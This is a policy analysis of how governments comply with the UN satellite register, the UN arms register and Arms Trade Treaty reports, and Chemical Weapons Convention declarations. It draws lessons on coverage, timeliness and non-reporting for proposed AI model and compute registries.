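# What compliance with international registration schemes predicts for AI registries

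## What the three schemes require and how compliance is measured

An international register is an international body's official record of the objects, transfers or facilities that governments report to it. The United Nations has kept one for objects launched into space since the early 1960s and one for transfers of major conventional weapons since 1992. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty are bound by the treaty to file a separate report on weapons transfers. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare chemicals and plants that could serve a weapons programme. Governments have met these duties unevenly for decades, and the record of who filed, when and in what detail is some of the best evidence on how a new register would fare. This evidence matters now because legislators have begun to require filings from artificial intelligence (AI) developers, and some researchers and officials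 want wider registers of AI models and the chips that run them.

### Registers and licences

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting and that an authority can refuse. A register records actions, usually after the event, and gives nobody the power to refuse them. The arms trade has both. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which the UN General Assembly adopted, requires a government to assess each arms export before authorising it, and to refuse if it finds an "overriding risk" of, for example, serious violations of international humanitarian law. The following year, the same government reports its transfers to the treaty's secretariat, which processes and publishes the reports. A missing report leaves a gap in the record but doesn't stop a shipment, so those who run a register need some other way to get governments to file.

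The three records serve different purposes. The satellite register helps a state that has been damaged by a space object find out whose object it was. The General Assembly created the arms register to build confidence, on the theory that governments misread each other less when they can see who is buying what. Chemical declarations give international inspectors their list of sites. A satellite entry with a slightly wrong orbit can still help identify the object, but a chemical declaration that omits a plant leaves the inspectors with an incomplete list.

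Licensing can also support registration. *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, 2023) draws on answers from 46 states and the European Space Agency. Several officials said that their governments authorise a launch only once the states involved have agreed which of them will register the satellite. One said that licensing makes operators keen to register because companies like the prestige. That is a guess about companies' motives, but licensing could plausibly help even if the guess is wrong, because a company that has applied for a licence has already handed over much of the information the register needs.

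### Satellites

The oldest of these duties is a request in resolution 1721 B, part of *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961). The UN General Assembly called on states launching objects into orbit or beyond to provide information "promptly" for a public registry. The resolution did not specify what kind of information states should send or how, as Di Pippo (2016), then director of UNOOSA, pointed out. States outside the later treaty still use this route. According to UNOOSA, Kenya, Malaysia, Monaco, the Philippines and Thailand made their latest filings under the resolution.

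The binding duty comes from the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, in force since 15 September 1976. It falls on the launching state, meaning a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can easily have three. A university in one country may buy a place on a rocket that a company from another country launches from the soil of a third. The launching states must then settle among themselves which one enters the object in its national registry, and that one becomes the state of registry. Article IV obliges it to give the UN five items:

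1. the name of the launching state or states;
2. a designator for the object, or its registration number;
3. the date and the territory or location of launch;
4. the basic orbit, consisting of the time per revolution (nodal period), the tilt against the equator (inclination) and the highest and lowest points (apogee and perigee);
5. the object's general function.

The state must send these details "as soon as practicable". The Convention sets no number of days, and UNOOSA found that governments read the phrase as anything from days to years. A state that files three years after launch is slow, but it is hard to say on what date it broke the treaty. The duty to report that an object has left orbit is even weaker, since it applies only "to the greatest extent feasible".

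The definition of a space object includes component parts, the launch vehicle and the vehicle's parts, so a spent rocket stage in orbit counts as well as the satellite it carried.

### Arms transfers

The UN Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA) is based on a General Assembly resolution, *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), and participation is voluntary. Governments report the number of items they imported and exported in the previous calendar year in seven categories, from battle tanks to missiles. The categories are defined by physical characteristics. For example, the original text defines a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carrying a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre. The first reports were due by 30 April 1993. A group of government experts later proposed moving the annual deadline to 31 May, which is still the deadline.

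Importers must name the supplying state and exporters must name the recipient, so each transfer should appear in the register twice. Anyone can then compare the two parties' reports. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the register, called this a "built-in verification mechanism" in *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), but acknowledged that not all reported transfers match.

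A government with no transfers should still file a nil report, to distinguish itself from governments that failed to report. Filing a blank form every year is tedious, and by 2016 nil reports had fallen along with reporting in general. A United Nations expert group therefore recommended a rolling nil report, valid for up to three years (United Nations, 2016). Rolling nil reports are now routine. A government files one by ticking a box in the online form, provided that it intends no imports or exports of major arms in that period (UNODA, *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026*, 2026). Governments can also report small arms, under what UNODA calls the "seven-plus-one" formula.

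The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, made much of this legally binding for its parties. Each party must submit an initial report on its laws and control lists within a year of joining, and then an annual report by 31 May on the previous year's exports and imports. A party may reuse what it sent to UNROCA. Reports may omit commercially sensitive or national security information, and they may cover either authorised or actual transfers. Two accurate reports can therefore disagree, for example when an exporter reports a licence for 40 armoured vehicles and the importer reports the 25 that arrived.

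### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. Many of their ingredients also have civilian uses, so the Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and attaches a filing duty to each:

- Schedule 1 holds chemical weapons agents such as sarin and sulphur mustard, and some of their immediate precursors, which have little or no peaceful use.
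- Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry makes in modest quantities, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks.
- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that have served as weapons or can help to make them, such as phosgene.

A fourth group, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals and could in principle switch to making more dangerous ones. Quantity thresholds exempt small users. For example, a plant that produces a Schedule 3 chemical must be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

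Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention files an initial declaration within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it, covering any weapons and weapons plants as well as its relevant industry. It then files annual declarations by the dates that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sets out in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Declarations on the past year are due within 90 days of its end, usually 31 March. Plans for Schedule 1 facilities are due at least 90 days before the year they cover, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites at least 60 days before. Governments report what has already happened in the space and arms schemes, but under the Convention they must also file forecasts, which international inspectors can use to plan their visits.

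### From the company to the record

In all three fields, the treaty binds a state, but a company often holds the information to be filed. A filing therefore goes through several parties and can stall with any of them.

| | Satellites | Arms transfers | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the facts | Satellite operator | Arms companies, armed forces, customs | Plant operators and traders |
| Who collects them nationally | Space agency, ministry or regulator | National point of contact | National authority |
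| Who receives them | UNOOSA, through the state's mission to the UN | UNODA or the treaty's secretariat | OPCW Technical Secretariat |
| Who can read them | Anyone | Anyone for UNROCA; for the treaty, all parties, and the public if the state agrees | The OPCW and, in part, other parties |
| Outside check on the contents | Tracking from the ground | The trading partner's report | Inspection |

The reporting chain for satellites is the best documented. Operators send their data to a national body, and UNOOSA found that the deadlines for doing so range from two days to three months after launch. That body usually passes the entry to the foreign ministry, and the state's permanent mission then delivers it to UNOOSA. When companies, universities and even space agencies have tried to file directly, UNOOSA has referred them to their governments.

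UNOOSA then checks that the filing came through the official channel and under the right legal instrument, that it does not conflict with the rule that each object has only one state of registry, and that the data have no technical faults. Its staff edit, translate and publish the filing. None of these steps establishes whether the satellite does what the entry says it does. Not every government can confirm this either. One official described a national registry office that has no power to inspect or verify and is not responsible for the correctness of what operators submit.

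Entries in the arms register reach readers even more directly, because the public database automatically shows whatever a government enters in the online form. Chemical declarations, by contrast, contain commercial secrets, so the OPCW keeps their contents confidential and publishes little more than which states filed and on what date. Outsiders can therefore check whether a state filed on time, but can hardly check whether its declaration is true.

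### Four measures and the missing total

"Compliance" with a register can mean at least four things. Coverage is the share of required entries that are in the register. Timeliness is the share of filings that arrive by the deadline. Detail is whether an entry contains enough information for readers to use it, and accuracy is whether that information is true and complete. Late or vague filings still count toward coverage, so only nonreporting, the failure to file at all, reduces it.

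The four measures can give very different results. Suppose a country gives satellite operators 60 days after launch to file. In one year they launch 50 satellites, and the registry office receives 20 filings, 19 of them within the 60 days. All 20 contain the five items that Article IV lists, but two misstate the satellite's function.

| Measure | Score | What it takes to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
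| Timeliness | 19 of 20, or 95% | The office's own files |
| Detail | 20 of 20, or 100% | The office's own files |
| Accuracy | 18 of 20, or 90% | Outside evidence about each satellite |
| Coverage | 20 of 50, or 40% | An outside count of launches |

An office that relied only on its own files would report excellent compliance for the year, but those files would be the same whether operators had launched 20 satellites or 500.

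Now suppose the 30 operators that had not filed all file four months late. Coverage rises to 100% and timeliness drops to 38%, even though the country's register is far better than before. Dividing on-time filings by filings due, instead of by filings received, gives 38% in both cases, so late filings no longer lower the rate. But the office, again, cannot get the number of filings due from its own files.

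This missing total is the hardest problem in measuring compliance, and it affects the three fields unequally. It is easiest to handle for satellites, because people not involved in the filing can track objects in orbit. The US Space Force assigns most of these objects an international designator, so UNOOSA can compare the number of satellites registered with the number launched. The result still depends on what is counted, since counting only satellites leaves out the rocket stages that the Convention also covers.

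For arms, it is easier to know how many states owe a report than how many weapons changed hands. In *Status of Reporting*, a presentation for the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat, Nijs (2026) could divide the reports received by the 115 due, since the newest of the treaty's 118 parties did not owe one yet. The resulting share of governments can be a very misleading guide to the share of trade reported. Only 75 states filed with UNROCA in 2025, yet UNODA estimates that the register covers roughly nine-tenths of the world's arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Comparing exporters' and importers' reports helps only where at least one of them has filed. If neither has, the transfer does not appear in the register, and only outside researchers can supply the missing record.

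The chemical scheme is the least transparent on this point. The OPCW lists 101 of the Convention's 193 parties as having declared their 2024 activities by the end of March 2026, 11 of them with nil declarations. Some of the other 92 surely had nothing to declare and some may have neglected to file, but the list does not separate them. Kuwait's declaration for 2024, for example, arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late, and contained declarable activities. Until that day, an outsider reading the list could not have told Kuwait apart from a country with no chemical industry. Even if every party filed, the declarations could still be incomplete, because each government has to find all the plants on its own territory.

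### AI registries

Proposed and existing AI registries differ in what they list. A model registry is an official record of AI models and their developers, while a compute registry covers AI chips, the data centres that house them, or large training runs. In both, who must file often depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of units of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion units of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, but an outsider usually has to estimate it.

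## Which satellites go unregistered and why

Governments have registered most of the satellites ever launched, but the share has fallen from about 98% in the Registration Convention's first decade to about 85% in early 2026. Much of the recent drop probably reflects late filing, because launches have grown faster than filings. A smaller group of satellites has stayed off the register for years, often because officials forgot to file or because each government involved thought another should. Few of these satellites appear to have been left off to keep them secret.

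### The coverage record

Each count of unregistered satellites compares a list of launches with governments' filings. *The 1976 Registration Convention* (Perek 1998) takes its list from COSPAR, an international committee on space research, and checks whether each functional object appears in the announcements the UN had issued by the end of 1997. It also cites an earlier UN report on the Convention's first ten years.

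*Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) counts payloads launched since the first satellite in 1957. Payloads are objects with a function of their own, unlike spent rocket stages and debris. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell compiled their list from US tracking data, published information and astronomers' observations. Their online update, *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* (McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani), extends the count to launches up to the end of 2016.

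The later figures come from UNOOSA, which gave totals in its 2023 study and has since posted rounded percentages on its web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, updated in February 2026.

| Launches covered | Registered | Share | Filings counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1976 to October 1986 | 1,438 of 1,474 | 97.6% | Early 1987 |
| November 1986 to December 1996 | 1,225 of 1,297 | 94.5% | End of 1997 |
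| 1957 to 2016 | 7,106 of 7,575 | 93.8% | 1 December 2017 |
| 1957 to late 2023 | 15,550 of almost 17,000 | About 92% | Late 2023 |
| 1957 to July 2025 | Not published | About 88% | July 2025 |
| 1957 to February 2026 | Not published | About 85% | February 2026 |

The decline is somewhat smaller than it looks in the table. Perek gave governments at least a year to register a satellite before he counted it as missing. UNOOSA's recent percentages cover everything launched to date, including satellites that went up the week before, so they fall whenever launches surge. The cut-off date can easily change the result by a few points. Using the register as it stood in July 2017, Jakhu and colleagues got 94.6% for launches up to the end of 2014 but 92% for launches up to April 2016.

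Disagreement about what counts as a satellite matters much less. In *Complications*, McDowell, an astronomer who has tracked registrations since the 1990s, lists 52 arguable cases among some 6,500 satellites. They include capsules of human ashes attached to rocket stages.

### Backlog or omission

Launches reached a record in 2025. *Satellite statistics*, on McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 4,526 payloads for the year, 3,720 of them from the United States. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026, UNOOSA's director reported that 28 states and one intergovernmental organisation had registered 2,636 functional objects in 2025.

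The second number is 58% of the first, but based on these totals alone, the share of 2025's satellites registered by December could be anywhere from zero to 58%. Governments often file months after a launch, so some of the 2,636 objects went up in earlier years, and some of 2025's satellites will enter the register in 2026 or later. The number of unregistered satellites grew in 2025 by the difference between the two totals, about 1,900.

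Finding the true share of satellites that are registered requires following one year's launches over time. In July 2017, Jakhu and colleagues could find registrations for only 15% of the 221 payloads launched in 2016. By December, UNOOSA had added recent US, Russian and Chinese filings to its database, and only 60 of the 2016 payloads were still missing, which put the registered share at roughly 73%. A backlog clears as filings arrive and UN staff process them, but a satellite that has been omitted can stay unregistered indefinitely because nobody is working on its registration.

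Most of the current gap looks like backlog. McDowell's statistics imply that about 25,000 payloads had been launched by the end of 2025. If 85% were on the register, about 3,750 were not, though this is a rough estimate because UNOOSA and McDowell don't count exactly the same objects. But only 469 payloads launched up to 2016 were unregistered in the 2017 count, so the great majority of the 3,750 must be more recent. Many are already in the queue. UNOOSA received registrations for 2,347 more objects in the first three months of 2026, and in late February it was still processing 24 submissions.

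Governments may still register a satellite that has gone unregistered for years. Jakhu and colleagues found about 140 that were registered ten or more years after launch.

### Suspected reasons

For each of the 469 payloads, Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell suggested a reason why no government had registered it. Their table, *Unregistered Satellites*, sorts the payloads as follows:

| Suspected reason | Payloads | Example |
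|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 140 | US launches in September and December 2013 |
| Government considered the object out of scope | 87 | Instrument packages released from larger craft |
| Confusion or dispute over who should register | 76 | Satellites of Intelsat and Inmarsat |
| State had not begun to register satellites | 66 | Iran, Singapore, Taiwan |
| State had filed nothing recently | 63 | Spain, whose last filing was in 2010 |
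| Probable deliberate omission | 20 | Soviet space weapons tests in 1966 |
| State registers some satellites and skips others | 17 | Italy, the Netherlands |

Only 20 of the omissions (4%) were probably deliberate. They include the two weapons tests, six Soviet planetary probes that never got beyond Earth orbit, two Chinese military satellites, and two manoeuvring US spacecraft that the US catalogue of space objects lists as debris.

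These are outsiders' guesses about what happened inside governments, and a deliberate omission can look the same as a forgotten registration. For example, the "accidental" group includes 38 Chinese satellites and four US military ones. Even if all 42 were left out deliberately, the deliberate share would rise only to 13%. A low share makes sense because other countries can usually see a satellite in orbit, so leaving it off the register hides little. A government that wants to hide a satellite's purpose can also register it under a vague description.

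The accidental omissions come in clusters. The United States apparently forgot to register its launches from two months of 2013, which left out 21 payloads. The European Space Agency (ESA) missed six from 2011 and 2012. Another 11 are Soviet satellites from the summer of 1970, and McDowell suspects that a single registration document was lost. These three clusters account for more than a quarter of the 140.

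The same kind of lapse would omit far more satellites today. If the US forgot to register one month of launches at 2025's rate, about 310 satellites would be missing, four times as many as had gone unregistered by 2016 because of disputes over who should register them. The register's coverage now depends largely on whether the US government keeps up with its filings.

Officials' own explanations mostly fit this picture. Those who spoke to UNOOSA in 2023 gave several reasons for leaving satellites unregistered:

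- Their state had not joined the Convention.
- Students had built the satellite for education or demonstration.
- The satellite had already re-entered the atmosphere.
- They expected another state to register it.
- Their state was not a launching state, so they had informed the UN under a different treaty.
- They were still waiting for the operator's data.

The second and third reasons are weak for parties to the Convention. The duty to register covers any object launched into Earth orbit or beyond, whatever its purpose, including a satellite that burns up after three weeks. Officials who gave these reasons may have misunderstood the rule, in which case training could help. Waiting for data delays registration, but following up with the operator should resolve this.

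Nobody is recorded as mentioning secrecy, but this is weak evidence that secrecy isn't a reason, because officials are unlikely to volunteer it and governments chose whether to take part. McDowell named the United States, China, Israel and Saudi Arabia as the states with the most unregistered satellites from launches before 2014. Of these, only the United States took part.

### How a satellite ends up without a state

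Some satellites go unregistered because each launching state expects another to register them. This is the hardest of these problems to fix with training, because it arises from the Convention itself. When a satellite has several launching states, such as one that procured the launch and another that hosted it, Article II leaves them to choose which will register it, but sets no deadline and no default. The Convention also provides no way to settle disputes.

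By custom, the state whose company owns a satellite usually registers it, and the state whose company provided the rocket does not. This fails when the owner's state doesn't accept that it is a launching state, because only a launching state can be the state of registry. The rocket provider's state, following custom, doesn't register the satellite either, so the satellite has no state of registry even though it has at least one launching state.

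Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over a space object, which gives governments a reason to avoid the role. Perek argued that the register is most valuable for getting states to acknowledge responsibility, since the orbital data they file soon go out of date. He also noted that the working satellite in the first collision between two space objects was unregistered.

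Inmarsat began as an intergovernmental satellite communications organisation based in London and later became a private company. The Convention lets such an organisation accept the duty to register by making a declaration, and requires member states that have joined the treaty to ensure that it does. Inmarsat never made a declaration, so it had no registry of its own. Its host country might still have registered its satellites under an older custom, as the United States did until 1981 for Intelsat, a similar organisation.

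In 2002, the United Kingdom told the UN that it was neither the launching state nor the state of registry for Inmarsat's satellites. For nine satellites launched between 1990 and 1998, the only remaining candidates were the countries that had supplied the rockets: the United States, Russia and France. None of them registered the satellites. Jakhu and colleagues call the British position questionable, arguing that the private company is British and should count as having "procured" the satellites from the organisation it replaced. This argument seems strained, because the Convention refers to procuring a launch, and the launches took place before the company took over. A stronger complaint is that the member states should collectively have made sure that Inmarsat accepted the duty to register. Intelsat and Inmarsat together account for 42 of the 76 payloads in the "who should register" group.

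**New Skies.** The second case involves private companies from the start. EJIL Blog's *Lost in Space* traces two communications satellites, NSS-7 and NSS-6, launched in April and December 2002:

1. New Skies, a Dutch company, ordered the satellites from Lockheed Martin, an American one.
2. Lockheed Martin built them and signed the launch contracts with Arianespace, a French company.
3. Arianespace launched them from French territory.
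4. Lockheed Martin handed them over to New Skies once they were in orbit.

France was clearly a launching state, since the rockets took off from its territory, but by custom it left registration to the owner's state. The United States had a weaker link to the launches, through the company that bought them. UNOOSA initially marked both satellites in its index as "for Netherlands". The Dutch government objected that New Skies had received the satellites only after parties outside Dutch jurisdiction had launched and positioned them. It accepted international responsibility for them under the Outer Space Treaty, but denied being a launching state or the state of registry.

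Whether the Netherlands had to register the two satellites depends on what "procure" means. The Dutch government's view was that New Skies bought satellites that were already in space, and that Lockheed Martin bought the launches. EJIL Blog reads the word more broadly and argues that New Skies procured the launches through its supplier, because it ordered the satellites for its own use and knew that someone would have to launch them. The broader reading seems better, because the narrow one lets any operator free its government of the duty to register by having the manufacturer sign the launch contract. But the Convention doesn't define "procure", and nobody had the authority to overrule the Dutch government. More than 15 years after the launches, neither satellite was on the register.

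In later tables, McDowell assigned the two satellites to France. He reasoned that if the launching country didn't want the responsibility, it should have made sure another state took it.

A satellite can also go unregistered by accident when it is sold for delivery in orbit. In 2001, an Ariane rocket put BSAT-2b, a satellite meant for a Japanese customer, into the wrong orbit. Because the contract provided for delivery in orbit, the satellite still belonged to its American manufacturer, and US registration officials apparently never heard about it. The Convention also forbids double registration, but France and Germany both registered the two Symphonie satellites.

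### Attempts to close the gaps

Governments recognised the problem in 2007, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 62/101. The resolution recommends that the states involved in a launch agree in advance which of them will register each object, and that they have their launch companies tell satellite owners to contact the right government (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024, *The need to improve registration practices*). These recommendations are not binding, but some governments have built the first into their licensing.

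Licensing lets a government deal with registration while the operator still needs its approval. One official told UNOOSA that their country enters a satellite in its national registry when it authorises the launch. Afterwards, the operator only has to supply the actual orbit, and the country files with the UN about two weeks later. Some countries also require their companies to get a permit wherever the launch takes place, which covers satellites that fly on foreign rockets. Others exempt defence or government satellites from licensing and must rely on the agencies that own them to report them.

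A licence requirement also depends on operators respecting a refusal. Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, wanted to test four communications satellites, each 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. In December 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio transmissions, turned down its application because it was concerned that the satellites were too small for the US military to track reliably. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket, in January 2018. In December 2018 it agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight. The licence was for radio use, not registration, but the weakness is the same. The FCC could punish Swarm only after the satellites were in orbit, whereas a launch company that insisted on seeing the licence could have kept them on the ground.

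Launch companies are well placed to make registration a condition of launch too, because there are far fewer of them than satellite operators and every satellite needs one to reach orbit. Some already ask for a state of registry before they will launch. In one case that UNOOSA heard about, several small satellites shared a rocket, and the future state of registry gave the launch company written confirmation that it would register the object. Countries with spaceports have also made standing agreements with their customers' governments, so officials don't have to negotiate each launch separately.

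After lift-off, however, the launch company can do nothing if the government that promised to register the satellite forgets to do so. A company may also hesitate to turn away a paying customer over paperwork unless its own government requires it to.

An EJIL Blog post proposes a way to give governments that incentive. The state that provides the launch site would become the state of registry unless another launching state agreed to take on the role. If this rule had applied to the New Skies satellites, France would have wanted to avoid registering them and would have made Arianespace require a state of registry in its contracts. Lockheed Martin would have passed the requirement on to New Skies, which would have had to get a commitment from the Dutch government before signing. SpaceX's standard launch contract already has a clause on registration, so the approach is commercially workable.

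The blog post concedes that amending the Convention would be of little use, since an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, and those with launch sites would probably refuse. It therefore suggests a General Assembly recommendation. Some launching countries already do roughly what the rule would require. They told UNOOSA that in extreme cases they had reluctantly registered a foreign satellite as a "last resort", to avoid leaving an "orphan".

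Some governments keep a supplementary registry, a separate national list of satellites they have a stake in but don't register with the UN. It might include foreign satellites launched from the country's spaceport, or satellites that a domestic company has sold abroad but still operates. The list can help officials notice when another state hasn't registered a satellite they expected it to register. Listing a satellite there doesn't put it on the UN register, though, and most of the officials UNOOSA asked had never heard of such registries.

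Masson-Zwaan and colleagues suggest that countries let foreign satellite companies into their markets only if the relevant launching state has registered the companies' satellites. A company would then have good reason to press its government to register its satellites. Unlike a launch company's demand, this pressure would continue after the satellite was in orbit. The rule would not help get student or military satellites registered, because their operators don't depend on access to foreign markets.

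Telling governments which satellites they have missed may be enough to fix accidental omissions. After McDowell published the first edition of his list in the 1990s, Canada and France registered all of their missing satellites, and Spain and South Korea followed in 1996. The timing doesn't prove that the list was the cause. In 2023, UNOOSA also went through the status of each country's satellites with the officials it interviewed, and then received registrations for some old ones. UNOOSA's online index, which lets governments look up their unregistered satellites, could serve the same purpose routinely, but as of February 2026 it was offline because of changes to the office's website.

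## Why many states do not report arms transfers

Many governments file no report at all under the arms schemes, whereas gaps in the satellite register usually concern particular satellites. More than 120 states a year reported to the UN arms register in the early 2000s, and about 75 do now. The Arms Trade Treaty makes reporting compulsory for its members, yet only 61% of those due to report had filed their latest report by late August 2026. Most of the reports that the UN register no longer receives were nil reports, which declare no transfers, and most of the treaty members that have never filed are small or poor. This suggests that thin staffing and low priority explain more of the non-reporting than secrecy does.

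### The voluntary register

By 2016, 170 UN members had filed with the register at least once, according to the UN expert group that reviewed it that year. Participation peaked in the early 2000s. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that more than 120 states participated twenty years earlier. The expert group's figures cover 2007 and 2012 to 2015, and most of the recent totals come from UNODA's disarmament yearbook and a presentation by Nijs.

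| Year of filing | States that filed | Nil reports | Reports of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2002 | More than 120 | | |
| 2007 | 113 | 60 | 53 |
| 2012 | 52 | 13 | 39 |
| 2013 | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| 2014 | 59 | 18 | 41 |
| 2015 | 54 | 14 | 40 |
| 2023 | 74 | | |
| 2024 | 65 | | |
| 2025 | 76 | | |
| 2026 (to 23 August) | 72 | | |

The nil figures are the expert group's totals multiplied by its percentages, so a few could be off by one. The 2025 and 2026 figures are each the sum of two numbers that Nijs lists side by side, apparently the reports in the register's database and a few that UNODA has posted only on its website.

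Between 2007 and 2015, yearly filings fell by 59. Nil reports accounted for about 46 of that drop, and reports of transfers for only 13. An average of 31 states a year reported exports in 2012–2015, about the same as in the previous four years. The number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27.

A few states export most of the world's arms, so the register could lose half its participants and still cover about nine-tenths of the trade. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the 20 largest exporters accounted for 98% of transfers between 2012 and 2021. UNIDIR found that all 20 had published export data through the register or the treaty, whereas only a handful had made such data public 30 years earlier. Their reports may cover less than 98% of transfers, though, because an exporter counts toward that figure even if it skipped some years. UNIDIR also warned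 that more states now assemble foreign-designed weapons at home under licence. Governments don't report these as transfers, so the register can miss a growing part of the trade even if every exporter reports.

Early counts have made the decline look worse than it is. By the end of August 2022, only 40 states had filed for that year, which would have been a record low, but later filings brought the total to about 65. In December 2024, the Argentine diplomat María Jimena Schiaffino, who chaired the 2024–2025 expert group on the register, told the group's opening session that participation had reached its lowest level since the register began (Ebo, *Opening of the session*, 2024). According to the UN's own totals, however, participation reached its lowest level more than a decade ago and has since recovered a little, from 52 states in 2012 to 65 in 2024.

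### The binding treaty report

Nijs gives two rates for each year of the treaty's reports: the rate at the members' next annual conference, usually in August, and the rate in August 2026, after years of late filing.

| Transfers made in | Reports due | Filed by the next conference | Filed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 53 (87%) |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 67 (75%) |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 79 (75%) |
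| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 81 (72%) |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 78 (69%) |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 70 (61%) |

Governments have had ten years to file their 2015 reports but only three months to file those for 2025, so the rates in the last column, which fall steadily from 87% to 61%, are not directly comparable. At the same stage, the 2025 round had a higher rate than every round from 2017 to 2023 for which Nijs gives one. The number of reports, however, has stalled. It was between 78 and 81 for each year from 2020 to 2024, even though eight more states owed a report for 2024 than for 2020.

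Some members file every year and others never do. The *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), which the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting prepared for the members' twelfth conference, says that as of March 2026, 63% of members had filed every report due. The picture was similar in August 2025, when Nijs counted 66 members that had filed every report, 24 that had filed some and 23 that had filed none. The 63% figure is somewhat generous because it includes members that filed years late and counts a new member that has filed its only report the same as a state that has filed ten.

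The treaty's secretariat told the working group that new members, many of which lacked established national control systems, were lowering the reporting rate. It said that by March 2026, 68% of all members had filed their report for 2024, compared with 83% of the 61 members that had owed a report since the first round.

These percentages imply that about 51 of the 61 original members had filed, and about 26 of the 52 that joined later, or roughly half. The original members' rate has hardly changed since the first round, when it was 87%. So about four points of the 19-point fall in the overall rate, from 87% to 68%, come from the original members, and the other 15 come from the lower rate among later members.

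A national control system is the set of laws and offices through which a government licenses arms imports and exports. A state with such a system can compile much of its report from its own licences, while a state without one has to ask customs, the police and the army what each of them bought, and may find that none of them kept a record. The lack of a control system is a plausible reason for the gap, but the 83% figure doesn't prove it, because the states that joined first were also the keenest, and many were European states with long experience of reporting arms exports.

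Some original members have done no better than the newcomers. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists five that had not filed any of the ten reports they owed: Guinea, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. A decade of membership has not made up for their small administrations. The date of joining probably matters mainly because different kinds of states joined at different times.

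The treaty covers much less of the world's arms trade than the voluntary register does. Its members account for less than half of world arms exports, since the United States has signed but not ratified it and Russia has not joined. It covers even less of the world's imports. The ATT Monitor, a research project that reviews the treaty reports every year, found about 500,000 major weapons listed as exports in the public reports for 2024 but only 30,000 listed as imports. At the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), the project's Alexandra Marksteiner attributed the difference to the many large importers outside the treaty.

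### What a legal duty adds

For transfers made in 2024, 69% of the states that owed a treaty report have filed one, while 39% of UN members have filed with the register. The treaty's legal force does not explain the whole difference, because states chose to join the treaty, and a government that volunteers for a reporting duty is more likely than average to file without one. The two schemes received almost the same number of reports, 78 for the treaty and 76 for the register.

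The better evidence that a legal duty helps is that governments rarely stop filing treaty reports once they start. Stohl and Bramlett found that of the 53 states that filed in the first round, 49 also filed for 2023, eight years later. The register's yearly filings fell by more than half over the eight years from 2007 to 2015. This comparison, too, overstates the treaty's advantage, because its first filers included many European states, which have also been the register's most reliable participants. But a binding deadline could plausibly help an official get data from other ministries every year, when they would put off a voluntary UN request.

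The duty to report has had much less effect on states that never set up a process for reporting. In October 2025, 23 members had never filed a treaty report. The Central African Republic and Togo have since filed their first.

Another reason for the treaty's higher reporting rate is that it lets governments keep their reports from the public, as about 30% of those filing do. The voluntary scheme makes every report public, so outside readers can now see more reports from it than from the binding treaty (72 compared with about 49 for transfers made in 2025).

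### Staff and records

No good survey explains why governments don't report arms transfers, because those that don't report tend not to answer surveys either. When the UN asked its members for their views on the register between 2013 and 2015, five states and the European Union replied. In early 2026, only 20 treaty members had answered the secretariat's survey on its reporting tools. Researchers therefore have to infer the causes mostly from patterns in which states report.

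The clearest pattern is that small or poor states are less likely to report. Stohl and Bramlett found that 41 members had not filed their 2024 report by October 2025, and that 26 of them were on the UN's lists of least developed countries or small island developing states. Checking the 72 members that had filed against the same lists gives another 15. So about 37% of the small or poor states had filed, compared with 79% of the rest. Small or poor states also make up 17 of the 23 members that had never filed.

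Paraguay told the Arms Trade Treaty's Working Group on Transparency and Reporting that reporting is hard because officials have to combine data from several institutions, reconcile administrative records with customs records, and get computer systems to work together. It filed most of its early treaty reports but missed those for 2020 to 2023. In the year to October 2025, it submitted all four missing reports and filed its 2024 report on time. Its officials evidently wanted to report but didn't manage to for several years.

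Poverty and small size don't always prevent a state from reporting, however. Nine of the 50 members that filed on time in 2025 were least developed countries or small islands, among them Benin, Sierra Leone and Palau. These governments presumably have no more staff than their neighbours, so someone in each must have made the report a yearly routine.

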